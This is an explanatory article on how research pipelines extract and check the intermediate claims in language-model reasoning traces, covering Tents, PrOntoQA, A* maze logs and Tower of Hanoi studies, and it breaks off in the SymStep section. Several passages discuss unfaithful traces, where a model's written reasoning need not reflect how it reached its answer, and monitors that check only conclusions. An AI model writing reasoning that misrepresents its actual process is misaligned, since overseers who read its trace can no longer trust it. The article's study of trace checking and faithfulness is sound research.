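# Extracting and checking the intermediate claims in a language model's reasoning trace

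## What an intermediate claim is and how one is extracted and checked

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. Most tests of these models grade only the final answer. The trace also contains many smaller claims made on the way to that answer, and these intermediate claims can be right or wrong regardless of whether the answer is correct. Researchers have therefore built pipelines that extract a list of separate claims from a trace and check each one.

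Researchers check intermediate claims for different reasons. Two models can reach the same score by quite different routes, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) want to measure that difference. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that answer accuracy does little to help a developer find out why a particular solution failed. Another reason is oversight, where a second model reads the first one's reasoning and flags what looks wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that a monitor that can only check conclusions will pass every trace that has a bad argument and a good answer.

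### A right answer with a false claim in it

Tents is a logic puzzle on a grid. The solver places one tent for each tree, directly above, below, left or right of it. Tents may not touch each other, even diagonally, and numbers at the edge give the tents in each row and column. Here is a very small instance:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Tents in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | tree | | 1 |
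| Row 2 | | | tree | 0 |
| Row 3 | | | | 1 |
| Tents in column | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

The only solution has tents at row 1, column 1 and at row 3, column 3. Suppose a model writes this trace, invented for the purpose:

1. Row 2 has no tents.
2. There is a tree at row 1, column 2, so its tent is at row 1, column 1 or row 1, column 3.
3. There is a tree at row 1, column 3, so the tent is at row 1, column 1.
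4. No tent is left to place in row 1.
5. There is a tree at row 2, column 3, so its tent is at row 3, column 3.
6. The tents are at row 1, column 1 and row 3, column 3.

Sentence 3 is wrong about the board because the cell at row 1, column 3 is empty. The correct reason for placing the first tent at row 1, column 1 is that column 1 needs a tent and this is its only cell beside a tree. A grader that compares sentence 6 with the solution still gives full marks.

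Real traces also reach right answers through false steps, at rates that vary considerably with the model and the questions. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, about 16 per cent. These were close calls, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. However, they had deliberately chosen questions that a smaller model had solved only by unsound reasoning. In solved Tents puzzles, Berdoz and colleagues measured a mean claim accuracy of 0.90, so about one checked claim in ten was wrong, or their pipeline had misread it.

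### Claims, occurrences and deduction steps

An atomic claim is one assertion that a checker can judge right or wrong on its own. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in scientific peer reviews, similarly defines a claim as atomic if it expresses exactly one checkable assertion. Sentence 6 above therefore contains two claims, and a plain statement of the solution to a nine-by-nine Sudoku contains 81. *Peerify* also requires that a claim make sense without its surroundings. "Its tent is at row 3, column 3" doesn't meet this requirement until someone replaces "its" with the specific tree.

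A claim occurrence is one place in the trace where a claim appears. Berdoz and colleagues record each occurrence as the claim paired with the number of the sentence that asserts it. The trace above makes eight different claims in ten occurrences, because sentence 6 repeats two earlier claims. A reader needs the positions to find the first error or to check whether a premise appeared before the conclusion that needs it.

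*Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a method that merges several traces on one question into a single graph, treats two sentences as the same claim only if they have the same entities, assertion and polarity. The wording can differ. A general rule and its application to a case count as different claims. For example, "no tent may stand on a tree" and "there is no tent at row 1, column 2" are different claims, even though the second follows from the first combined with the puzzle board.

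A deduction step is the link from the premises a trace uses to the claim it draws from them. In sentence 3 the conclusion, a tent at row 1, column 1, has two premises: the pair of possible cells from sentence 2 and the supposed tree at row 1, column 3. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give an exact definition of premises. Write F(s | P) = 1 if a checker can verify statement s from the set P of earlier statements alone, and 0 if it cannot. Then P is the premise set of s when

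- F(s | P) = 1, and
- F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

The premises together are enough to support the conclusion, and each one is needed. If either premise in sentence 3 is removed, the conclusion no longer follows.

Two kinds of claim need special handling. A tentative claim is an assumption made for the sake of argument ("suppose the tent is at row 1, column 3"). It may be dropped later in the trace, so counting it as an error would be unfair. Yeadon and colleagues treat trying an approach and dropping it as exploration, but they still count a false statement made while exploring as false. The truth of a state-dependent claim depends on how far the solution has got. Sentence 4 is an example, because row 1 still had one tent left to place until sentence 3 placed it.

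### Ground truth

Every check needs an independent standard, called the ground truth. For the Tents trace, the printed board shows where the trees are, and the known solution shows where the tents go. Other pipelines use a simulator, a program that replays the moves under the puzzle's rules, or take a set of premises as given and determine what follows from them.

Outside puzzles, the standard that claims are checked against may be unreliable. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They also had two language models look for the first false step in all 237 solutions, and physicists independently did the same for 174 of them. When the models and the physicists both named a step, they named the same one only 51.4 per cent of the time. Much of the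 work on checking intermediate claims therefore uses grid puzzles and formal logic, where there is no dispute about whether a claim is true.

### The four stages of a pipeline

Pipelines differ a great deal in their details, but they share four stages.

One simple way to split a trace is to cut it at the end of each sentence or at blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that the size of the resulting pieces varies with the format of the model's training data. Some researchers therefore split the trace by grammatical role, or prompt a language model to split it.

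**Extracting the claims.** Rule-based extraction finds claims with fixed patterns or a grammar, so the same text always gives the same output. In language-model extraction, a researcher prompts a model to list the claims in the trace. Berdoz and colleagues combine the two methods.

Cleaning the list of extracted claims can be minimal. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a method that only strips bullets and numbering from the extractor's output and drops empty lines. A more thorough pipeline adds screening, a later pass that removes claims the trace does not contain and repairs badly formed ones. Cleaning may also merge duplicates, which risks losing track of separate occurrences of the same claim.

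To check the claims, the pipeline compares each one with the ground truth. To check the reasoning between claims as well, it must first recover the deduction steps. If it uses a logic solver to check those steps, it must also translate them from ordinary sentences into a formal logical language. This translation is called autoformalization, and a language model usually does it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

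Extraction is faithful if the trace actually makes the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a trace asserts "there is a tree at row 1, column 3", but the tree is actually at row 2, column 3. A good extractor must list the claim as stated, because correcting the position would remove the error before anyone could check it. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* therefore requires the extractor to copy each claim as written, even when it is implausible or contradicts another. The prompt in *Reasoning Consensus* forbids adding information that the trace does not contain.

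Correctness means that the claim is true, which is checked against the ground truth. The supposed tree fails this check, and both tent positions pass it.

A claim is valid if it follows from the premises the trace cites for it. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) checks this with a logic solver. Premises p entail a conclusion q exactly when p ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable, that is, when no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The solver tests whether p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬q are each satisfiable. If only p ∧ q is, the premises entail the conclusion. If only p ∧ ¬q is, they contradict it, and if both are, they leave it undetermined.

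A claim can be true without following from the steps before it. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator. The answer is correct, but crossing out the digits does not justify it, because the same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong.

The Tents trace has the reverse fault. Its first tent follows from the premises in sentence 3, but one of those premises is false. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step from a false premise an accumulation error. Berdoz and colleagues would mark the same claim correct, because they compare tent positions with the known solution. Neither group is wrong, since they measure different things, but their error rates can't be compared without explaining that difference.

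A trace is faithful if the model relied on its claims to reach the answer. Checking the written claims can't establish this, because even a sound trace might have had no effect on the answer, so the researcher has to run the model again. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, one could alter sentence 3 to put the tent at row 1, column 3 and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the sentence probably had little effect on it, although the model might also have noticed the alteration and recovered. Earlier experiments that Nwadike and colleagues review found answers that stayed the same after substantial edits to the reasoning.

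The literature does not use these terms consistently. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some authors use "faithfulness" for agreement between a text and its source, and others for agreement between a trace and the model's internal process. In work on mathematics, "validity" often means just correctness. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid if its steps are both correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another.

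### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well an extractor works. Precision is the share of extracted claims that are in the trace, and recall is the share of the trace's claims that the extractor found.

The Tents trace has ten claim occurrences. If an extractor returns eight items and six of them are in the trace, its precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Listing the false claim about the tree counts as a success, because both measures depend on whether a claim is in the trace, not whether it is true.

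If the false tree is among the four missing occurrences, the trace will appear to have no errors. If either of the two invented items is false, the model will be marked wrong for something it didn't write.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A reader can measure precision by looking for each extracted claim in the text, but measuring recall requires making a complete list of the claims in the trace. *Peerify* used a list that a language model had drafted and people had verified. Against that list, three extractors had almost the same precision, between 0.87 and 0.89, but their recall ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. The extractors were tested on peer reviews, not reasoning traces, so the values may not carry over. A built-in limit can also restrict what an extractor returns. The one in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* never returns more than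 ten claims, however long the answer is.

Fixed patterns tend to miss claims in free prose because they match only the wordings their author foresaw, and a model can write that a cell is empty in many ways. A language model used as the extractor can handle varied wording, but because it generates its list of claims as text, it may add a claim that the trace only implies, or a plausible one that is not in the trace.

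## Parsing traces written in a known grammar: PrOntoQA and A* search traces

Rule-based extraction works well on its own when the researcher knows in advance every form a sentence can take. In PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions from 2022, a small grammar generates all the sentences in the questions and worked examples, and the best model of the time mostly copied that style. In more recent experiments on mazes, researchers train a small model only on logs of the A* search algorithm, so the model has no other way of writing. Each well-formed line then has exactly one meaning, and the program that generated the problem already contains the solution. Extraction is then ordinary parsing, and the pipeline needs no language model. Prompting for a fixed format gives weaker control because the model may not follow it.

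### How PrOntoQA builds a question

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, wanted to find out whether models that answer logic questions correctly also reason correctly. Their program builds each question in four steps:

1. It generates an ontology, a small hierarchy of three to ten concepts with properties attached. For example, every cat is a carnivore, and every carnivore is not herbivorous.
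2. It places an individual somewhere in the hierarchy ("Fae is a cat") and walks upward for a set number of steps, called hops. These steps form the gold proof, which serves as the reference solution.
3. It turns the ontology into sentences with a simple grammar. These become the text of the question.
4. It turns the gold proof into sentences with the same grammar.

Each sentence in PrOntoQA corresponds to a logical formula. "Fae is a cat" is cat(fae), and "every cat is a carnivore" is ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)). Each hop applies modus ponens, the rule that f(a) and ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) give g(a). The grammar is small enough that a parser can recover the formula from the sentence.

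Saparov and He also took precautions against guessing. Many questions use invented words, such as "wumpus" in place of "cat", so that general knowledge doesn't help. They added a distractor sentence because, without it, InstructGPT could answer almost perfectly by checking whether the property in the question appeared with or without a "not".

### How the checker tests each sentence

Before each new question, the model sees eight solved examples in the same grammar. Saparov and He's Algorithm 1 then parses the question, the gold proof and the model's trace into formulas. It goes through the trace in order and tries to prove each sentence from the question and from the sentences it has already accepted:

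- It accepts a sentence at once if the question contains it or if the trace has already proved it.
- For a sentence about an individual, such as "Fae is a carnivore", it looks for a general rule that ends in "is a carnivore". It then tries to prove the condition of that rule, "Fae is a cat", in the same way.
- For a general sentence, such as "every cat is a mammal", it looks for a chain of rules in the question that leads from cats to mammals.

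If a proof exists, the algorithm accepts the sentence and records the premises and the number of steps. The trace counts as a correct proof if the accepted sentences include the gold proof's final conclusion.

Saparov and He label each sentence for validity, atomicity and utility. A sentence is strictly valid if it follows by copying a statement from the question or applying modus ponens, the two rules used in gold proofs. It is broadly valid if its proof needs a further rule. The algorithm tries only one, which combines general statements, such as deriving "cats are mammals" from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals". A sentence with no proof is invalid.

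A sentence is atomic if it follows from earlier sentences in exactly one proof step, and non-atomic if it skips one or more steps. A misleading sentence starts from the gold proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. Saparov and He call the other sentences "correct", meaning only that they do not leave the gold proof at that point.

Suppose the question is: "Every cat is a carnivore. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Every carnivore is a mammal. Fae is a cat. True or false: Fae is not herbivorous." The invented trace below shows the labels.

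| Sentence in the trace | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fae is a cat. | strictly valid, atomic, correct | The question states it. |
| 2. Every cat is a mammal. | broadly valid, non-atomic, misleading | It joins two general rules, and the gold proof does not involve mammals. |
| 3. Fae is a carnivore. | strictly valid, non-atomic, correct | The trace has not stated that cats are carnivores. |
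| 4. Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid | The question states only the converse. |
| 5. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | strictly valid, atomic, correct | The question states it. |
| 6. Fae is not herbivorous. | strictly valid, atomic, correct | It follows from sentences 3 and 5. |

This proof fails Saparov and He's strictest measure because sentence 3 skips a step. A second measure also allows broadly valid steps but not skipped ones, so the proof fails that too. It passes the two measures that allow skipped steps. Sentence 4 doesn't affect any of the four results because it isn't on the path to the conclusion.

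### What the checker found, and what it could not parse

In September 2022 Saparov and He tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT in 48 experiments of 400 questions each. Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. On its five-hop questions with invented words, 93.2 per cent of steps were strictly valid, 2.4 per cent broadly valid and 5.9 per cent invalid (the published shares add up to 101.5). When the question listed its rules in the reverse order of the proof, only 54.5 per cent of the five-hop proofs were valid.

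The labels help explain why so many proofs failed even though most steps were sound. In failed proofs, the first departure from the gold proof was usually a misleading step that was strictly valid and atomic. The model drew a correct conclusion that did not help, and often never returned to the gold proof. A checker that tested only validity would have passed these steps.

Saparov and He also compared proof accuracy with answer accuracy. The loosest measure of proof accuracy tracked answer accuracy best, while the strictest tracked it poorly, and they concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning. However, some of that agreement is unavoidable because the algorithm fills in missing steps itself. A trace consisting only of "Fae is not herbivorous" would pass the loosest measure without containing any reasoning.

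The checker counted unparseable sentences as incorrect, so it penalized a sound deduction in unexpected words as much as a false one. An extractor that silently drops such sentences has the opposite bias and can make a trace look more correct than it is.

This matters more for later models. McGinness and Baumgartner (*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, 2025) tested six models from December 2023 and August 2024 on PrOntoQA questions, giving them at most a short set of instructions and an example. To miss fewer steps, they replaced the original parser with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library that accepts a wider range of wording. Their program reduces each response to a list of simple facts and rules, then searches that list for every step of the reference proof.

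The looser parser came with a looser check, which passes any response that contains all the required steps, even if it also contains false statements. A second check, on the order of the steps, depends heavily on how a response is presented. Claude 3 Opus consistently wrote each rule before the fact it applied to, so the check rarely classified it as following a strategy that starts from facts. With these checks, McGinness and Baumgartner found only a weak positive correlation between correct reasoning and correct answers in the 2024 models.

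The logic in PrOntoQA is also very narrow. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, that covers a complete set of deduction rules. These include proof by contradiction, which begins with a tentative assumption, so a checker for such proofs must also track which assumptions are still in force.

### Replaying a search log

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, controlled the training as well as the questions. They trained a small Qwen model from random weights, with its vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, so it had no training on ordinary language. Each training example contained a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, the log of an A* search through it, and the resulting path, which they call the plan.

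A* finds a shortest path by keeping an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell n it records g(n), the number of steps from the start, and h(n), an estimate of the number of steps left to the goal. In these mazes h(n) is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest g(n) + h(n) from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

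The log has one line for each operation, with the cell's coordinates followed by g and h. Take a tiny maze whose only free cells are (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), with the start at (1,1) and the goal at (2,2). Its log would be:

```
create 1 1 c0 c2
close 1 1 c0 c2
create 1 2 c1 c1
close 1 2 c1 c1
create 2 2 c2 c0
close 2 2 c2 c0
```

A validator reads the model's log from the top and carries out each operation on its own pair of lists. Lines in the log are state-dependent claims, because closing (2,2) is legal only after an earlier line has created it. Replaying the log settles each one at the moment it occurs. The validator recognises seven kinds of error:

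| Error | A change to the log above that would cause it |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line lacks its last number. |
| Wall exploration | A line creates (2,1), which is a wall. |
| Invalid neighbour | A line creates (2,2) straight after (1,1) closes, though the two touch only diagonally. |
| Not in open list | A line closes (2,2) before any line has created it. |
| Already closed | A second line closes (1,1). |
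| Goal not reached | The log stops after the fifth line. |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The log is legal, but the model's answer is a different path. |

A single error makes the whole trace invalid. The validator reports only the first error because one bad operation can make many later ones illegal. None of the seven kinds of error covers closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest f-value on the open list (the score A* uses to choose the next cell), and Valmeekam and colleagues did not check traces for optimality. A valid trace is therefore a legal search, but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

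### Right answers with invalid traces

The share of correct plans that came with an invalid trace depended on the type of maze. One model, trained on loop-free mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, found a correct plan for 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same kind, and 2.3 per cent of those plans had an invalid trace. Another model, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2 per cent of new ones, and 18.9 per cent of its correct plans had an invalid trace.

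The gap widened on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on mazes whose A* logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. Within that range, 12.1 per cent of its correct plans had invalid traces. For mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figure was 48.2 per cent, although the model solved only 16.2 per cent of these mazes.

The all-or-nothing standard explains part of this. An operation takes about five tokens, so a log of 4,000 tokens has about 800 operations. If each operation independently had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, only about 45 per cent of such logs would be free of errors, so a model could make very few false claims and still produce an invalid trace more than half the time. The share of valid traces can't be compared with a mean claim accuracy, such as the 0.90 that Berdoz and colleagues measured in solved Tents puzzles.

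Parsing errors were the most common first error, ending the check for 35.8 per cent of the Wilson-trained model's responses across all the kinds of maze tested. A PrOntoQA sentence in unfamiliar words may be a sound claim that the parser failed to recognise, but a malformed line in a search trace can't be, because the model has only one way to record an operation. In another 8.2 per cent of responses, the search was legal but the plan did not match it, which raises doubt about whether the model uses its trace to produce the answer.

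### Training on traces from other mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces in the training data. Each maze kept its correct plan but received the A* log of a different maze. The log still had the right form, but its contents were unrelated to the problem.

Models trained this way produced no valid traces but still found plans. On the loop-free mazes, the swapped model solved 83.3 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0 per cent for one trained on plans alone. On the mazes with random walls, the swapped model solved 89.1 per cent and the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2 per cent. The advantage on the random-wall mazes held in two repeats, one with different starting weights and one with a different shuffle.

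Further training with reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the link between trace and answer. In the normal model for randomly walled mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In the normal model for loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 97 to 98 per cent.

This raises a serious objection to checking intermediate claims, because a pipeline can extract a claim perfectly and judge it correctly, yet the model may not have relied on it. For example, a checker would correctly find that the swapped models' traces were full of illegal moves, but those moves would not explain why a particular plan succeeded or failed.

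### The argument that traces need not mean what they seem to mean

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding a correct final answer and ignoring the content of the trace, so nothing in the training pushes the trace to be a valid derivation. The trace may sound like a person thinking because the model learned from human writing. In their view, an "aha" in the text is not evidence that the model had a sudden insight.

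They suggest that a trace might help in another way, by acting as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some extra text PA may make a correct answer more likely:

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

This condition does not require PA to be true, or even readable. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative. Their main claim is only that traces can have a meaning people can interpret but "don't necessarily have to", and that any match between the text and the model's computation may be "spurious rather than causal". They exclude tool calls from the argument because an outside program has to be able to act on them.

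They advise verifying the solution rather than judging its trustworthiness by the trace. They cite an experiment by members of the same group in which people who could not check the answers saw either the answer alone or the answer with a trace or summary. The added text made participants more willing to accept answers, including incorrect ones.

The argument is only about whether a checked list of claims explains the model's answer. The list still accurately describes what the model wrote, and any false claim in it is still false.

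### How far the results carry over to large models

The maze experiments show that a model can give correct answers with invalid traces, even after training only on valid ones. Because the validator parses the traces exactly, extraction errors can't explain this mismatch. Valmeekam and colleagues also show that on this task a trace can raise accuracy even when it is unrelated to the problem.

The swapped-trace results do not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores its trace, because that model may have learned to use information that the swapped model never had. Testing this requires changing a step in the trace and checking whether the answer changes. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) applies such tests to small models trained on artificial three-part chains. Measured reliance on one part fell from 1 to 0 when the training data moved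 that part to the front, so even on one simple task, whether a model uses part of its trace can depend on how the training traces were laid out.

Models trained on swapped traces also did much worse on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems used in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). Its solutions have a fixed form, such as "Define Salt Marsh's Manatee as A; so A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21", so a program can check each step's inputs and arithmetic. Models trained on swapped solutions answered 82 per cent of problems like those in training, mostly because they could solve the short ones. On problems longer than those in training, they scored about 17 per cent, barely above the roughly 15 per cent they would score by always answering zero. Models trained on correct solutions scored between 58 and 83 per cent on the same longer problems,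 so the content of the training traces evidently mattered on this task.

Even so, training on correct solutions did not guarantee that the model's own solutions would be valid. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the normal model's correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In the example above, a later step might use A instead of another quantity that also equals 21, and a checker that compared only the numbers would miss the error.

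In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues lightly scrambled the training traces. None of the resulting model's traces passed the checker, but its accuracy stayed about the same, even on longer problems. Heavier scrambling lowered accuracy sharply. A lightly scrambled trace still contains most of the original information, so a validity of zero under a strict check does not mean the traces have no useful content. Puduppully and colleagues say their results do not show that chain of thought is unimportant.

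The evidence from a larger model is weaker than the main result. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, already trained on ordinary text, on A* logs in structured English. Training on plans alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy on the loop-free mazes, so traces could improve it very little. The model trained on correct traces did better than the one trained on swapped traces on all five kinds of maze, and on four of the five the swapped-trace model did worse than the one trained on plans alone. Valmeekam and colleagues present these results as preliminary support for their findings, but the results fit at least as well with the view that correct traces help.

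The maze study and the position paper come from the same group at Arizona State University, and the iGSM study shares some of its members, so the three are not independent confirmation. Their small models also differ greatly from a reasoning model that writes prose. The maze models learned only coordinates and costs, while a large model has learned from a vast amount of text in which premises and conclusions usually do belong together. That may make its traces more meaningful, or it may only make them more convincing. Valmeekam and colleagues consider it practically impossible to validate the traces of a model like DeepSeek's R1, which can write dozens of pages of ambiguous prose for a simple question. Logic puzzles are somewhat closer to this case than mazes are, because the ground truth is just as firm even when the trace is ordinary prose.

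## Matching patterns in a format the prompt demands: The Illusion of Thinking and SymStep

Large reasoning models write their traces in ordinary prose, so no parser can read everything in them. But a researcher can tell the model to write part of the trace in a fixed format, then extract that part exactly with a short pattern and check it with a program. The part can be as large as a complete solution or as small as one deduction, and its size determines which claims the researcher can extract.

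### Asking for complete lists of moves

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this method to study how reasoning models behave as puzzles get harder. The group, at Apple, chose four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.
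- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges N stacked blocks into a target arrangement and may move only the top block of a stack.

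Each prompt explains the rules and a notation for moves. In Tower of Hanoi, a move is written as the disk, its starting peg and its destination peg, so [2, 0, 1] moves disk 2 from peg 0 to peg 1. The final answer must be a list that begins with "moves =". The prompt also tells the model that whenever it explores a possible solution in its thinking, it must "always include the corresponding complete list of moves". If the model does this, the trace contains every attempt in a form that a program can read.

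Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model for each puzzle at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, because they could inspect these models' traces. The analysis of attempts inside the trace covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The findings describe models from that period and don't show what current models can do.

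### From the trace to a list of checked attempts

Here is an invented trace for a tower of two disks:

```
The small disk has to get out of the way first.
moves = [[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 2], [1, 2, 1]]
No, that puts disk 2 on top of disk 1.
moves = [[1, 0, 1], [2, 0, 2], [1, 1, 2]]
Each disk moves twice, so this is the shortest way.
moves = [[1, 0, 1], [2, 0, 2], [1, 1, 2]]  # final
```

The pipeline handles it in six steps:

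1. Regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of text patterns, search for lists labelled "moves =" and for bracketed lists without the label. They find three lists here.
2. The program deletes comments, such as "# final", and rewrites moves in the standard notation if the model has varied it.
3. It discards matches that do not have the structure of a solution. All three lists pass.
4. It records where each list occurs, as a number of tokens divided by the length of the trace.
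5. It removes duplicates and keeps the first copy, so the third list disappears.
6. A simulator plays each remaining list from the starting position and compares the result with the goal.

For every Tower of Hanoi move, the simulator checks that the pegs exist, that the starting peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that it does not land on a smaller one. The first list fails at its second move, and the simulator records the move number and the kind of error. The second list succeeds. A longer solution would also have counted as correct, since Shojaee and colleagues do not require the shortest one.

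The record for this trace therefore shows one wrong attempt followed by a right one. It doesn't contain the false statement that each disk moves twice (disk 2 moves once).

### Where the right and wrong attempts appeared

On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote a correct solution early in its trace and then explored incorrect ones. On moderately hard puzzles, correct solutions mostly came late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, the trace contained no correct solution, and the model often stayed with an early wrong one.

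For Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues also measured the share of attempts that were correct in each successive segment of the trace. With one to four disks, the share tended to fall or fluctuate as the trace went on. With five to seven it rose slightly, and with eight or more it stayed close to zero throughout.

Removing duplicates may have exaggerated the pattern on easy puzzles. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi is unique, so a model that returns to it writes the same list of moves again. Suppose the correct list appears a fifth of the way through the trace, a wrong one halfway, and the correct one again near the end. The pipeline keeps only the first two, so the model appears to have found the answer and then abandoned it, even though it returned to it later. Wrong lists can differ in many ways, so the rule probably removes fewer of them. The size of this effect is hard to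 judge without a count of the lists removed.

The position of the first failed move gives more detail than a pass or fail. In an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. With ten disks and 1,023 moves, it came around move 100, while in River Crossing with three pairs it came as early as move 4 of 11. Shojaee and colleagues argue that the models did not fail merely because they ran out of room, since these errors came long before the end of the list. Even when the models were given an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they still began to fail at about the same sizes.

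However, knowing which move failed does not explain why it failed. The model may have planned badly, or planned well and lost track of a disk. The prose around the list of moves contains evidence that would distinguish these two causes, but the pipeline ignores that prose.

### What the record leaves out

The pipeline extracts only whole attempts, so it misses the reasoning between them. Shojaee and colleagues print part of a trace on River Crossing with two pairs, in which Claude sends both actors across first. The trace then includes a claim that this breaks a rule, which they mark as a false alarm because both agents were still on the other bank. They found this error about the state of the puzzle by reading the trace, and checking every list of moves would not have revealed it.

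The pipeline also misses any attempt that the model does not write out in full. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment on the Apple study, notes that models working on large puzzles skipped the intermediate lists and went straight to the final one. More generally, *ReasonIF* (2025) reports that many leading reasoning models seem to follow instructions in their answers but often fail to do so in their traces.

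Full compliance with the prompt would sometimes have been impossible. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a twelve-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens. Writing it once in the thinking and again in the answer would take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. With ten disks, there is room for about five complete attempts and an answer. The token limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, but it restricts what we can learn from the record on larger puzzles.

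Shojaee and colleagues filtered out samples in the wrong format, whereas Saparov and He counted unparseable sentences as incorrect. Filtering can distort the sample if following the format is related to success. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that models given mathematics problems with added constraints were more likely to break a constraint when they solved the problem correctly. If the same held for move lists, the filter would have removed successes more often than failures, but this is only a possibility because the constraints in the mathematics problems were different.

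### The crossings that had no solution

In the best-known criticism of the study, Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues' original River Crossing tests included puzzles that cannot be solved, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Efimova had proved this for the closely related missionaries and cannibals problem in *River Crossing Problems* (2018). Her proof for a smaller case, four pairs and a boat for two, shows the method. There are 26 permitted arrangements of people and boat, and no series of legal crossings connects the group containing the start to the group containing the goal.

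The simulator correctly rejected every proposed solution to these puzzles, but The Illusion of Thinking should not have counted the rejections as failures of reasoning. A model that wrote "this crossing is impossible" would have made a true and important claim, but the pipeline had no pattern to match it.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues respond by restricting the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They call the larger cases less suitable because the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably", but they do not say outright that those cases had no solution. They argue that their main finding stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. This answers the objection for the smaller puzzles but leaves less evidence about how performance changes with size.

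*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. The model reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. On Tower of Hanoi, the results were closer to the original ones. The model still failed at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time.

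### One deduction per line: SymStep

Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SymStep*, prescribe a much smaller unit. Their main test is the logic grid puzzle, in which the solver uses clues to match people with attributes such as pets or jobs, and each value belongs to exactly one person. The model writes one line per turn, in one of two forms:

```
DEDUCE: Person, attribute, Value
DEDUCE: Person, attribute, NOT Value
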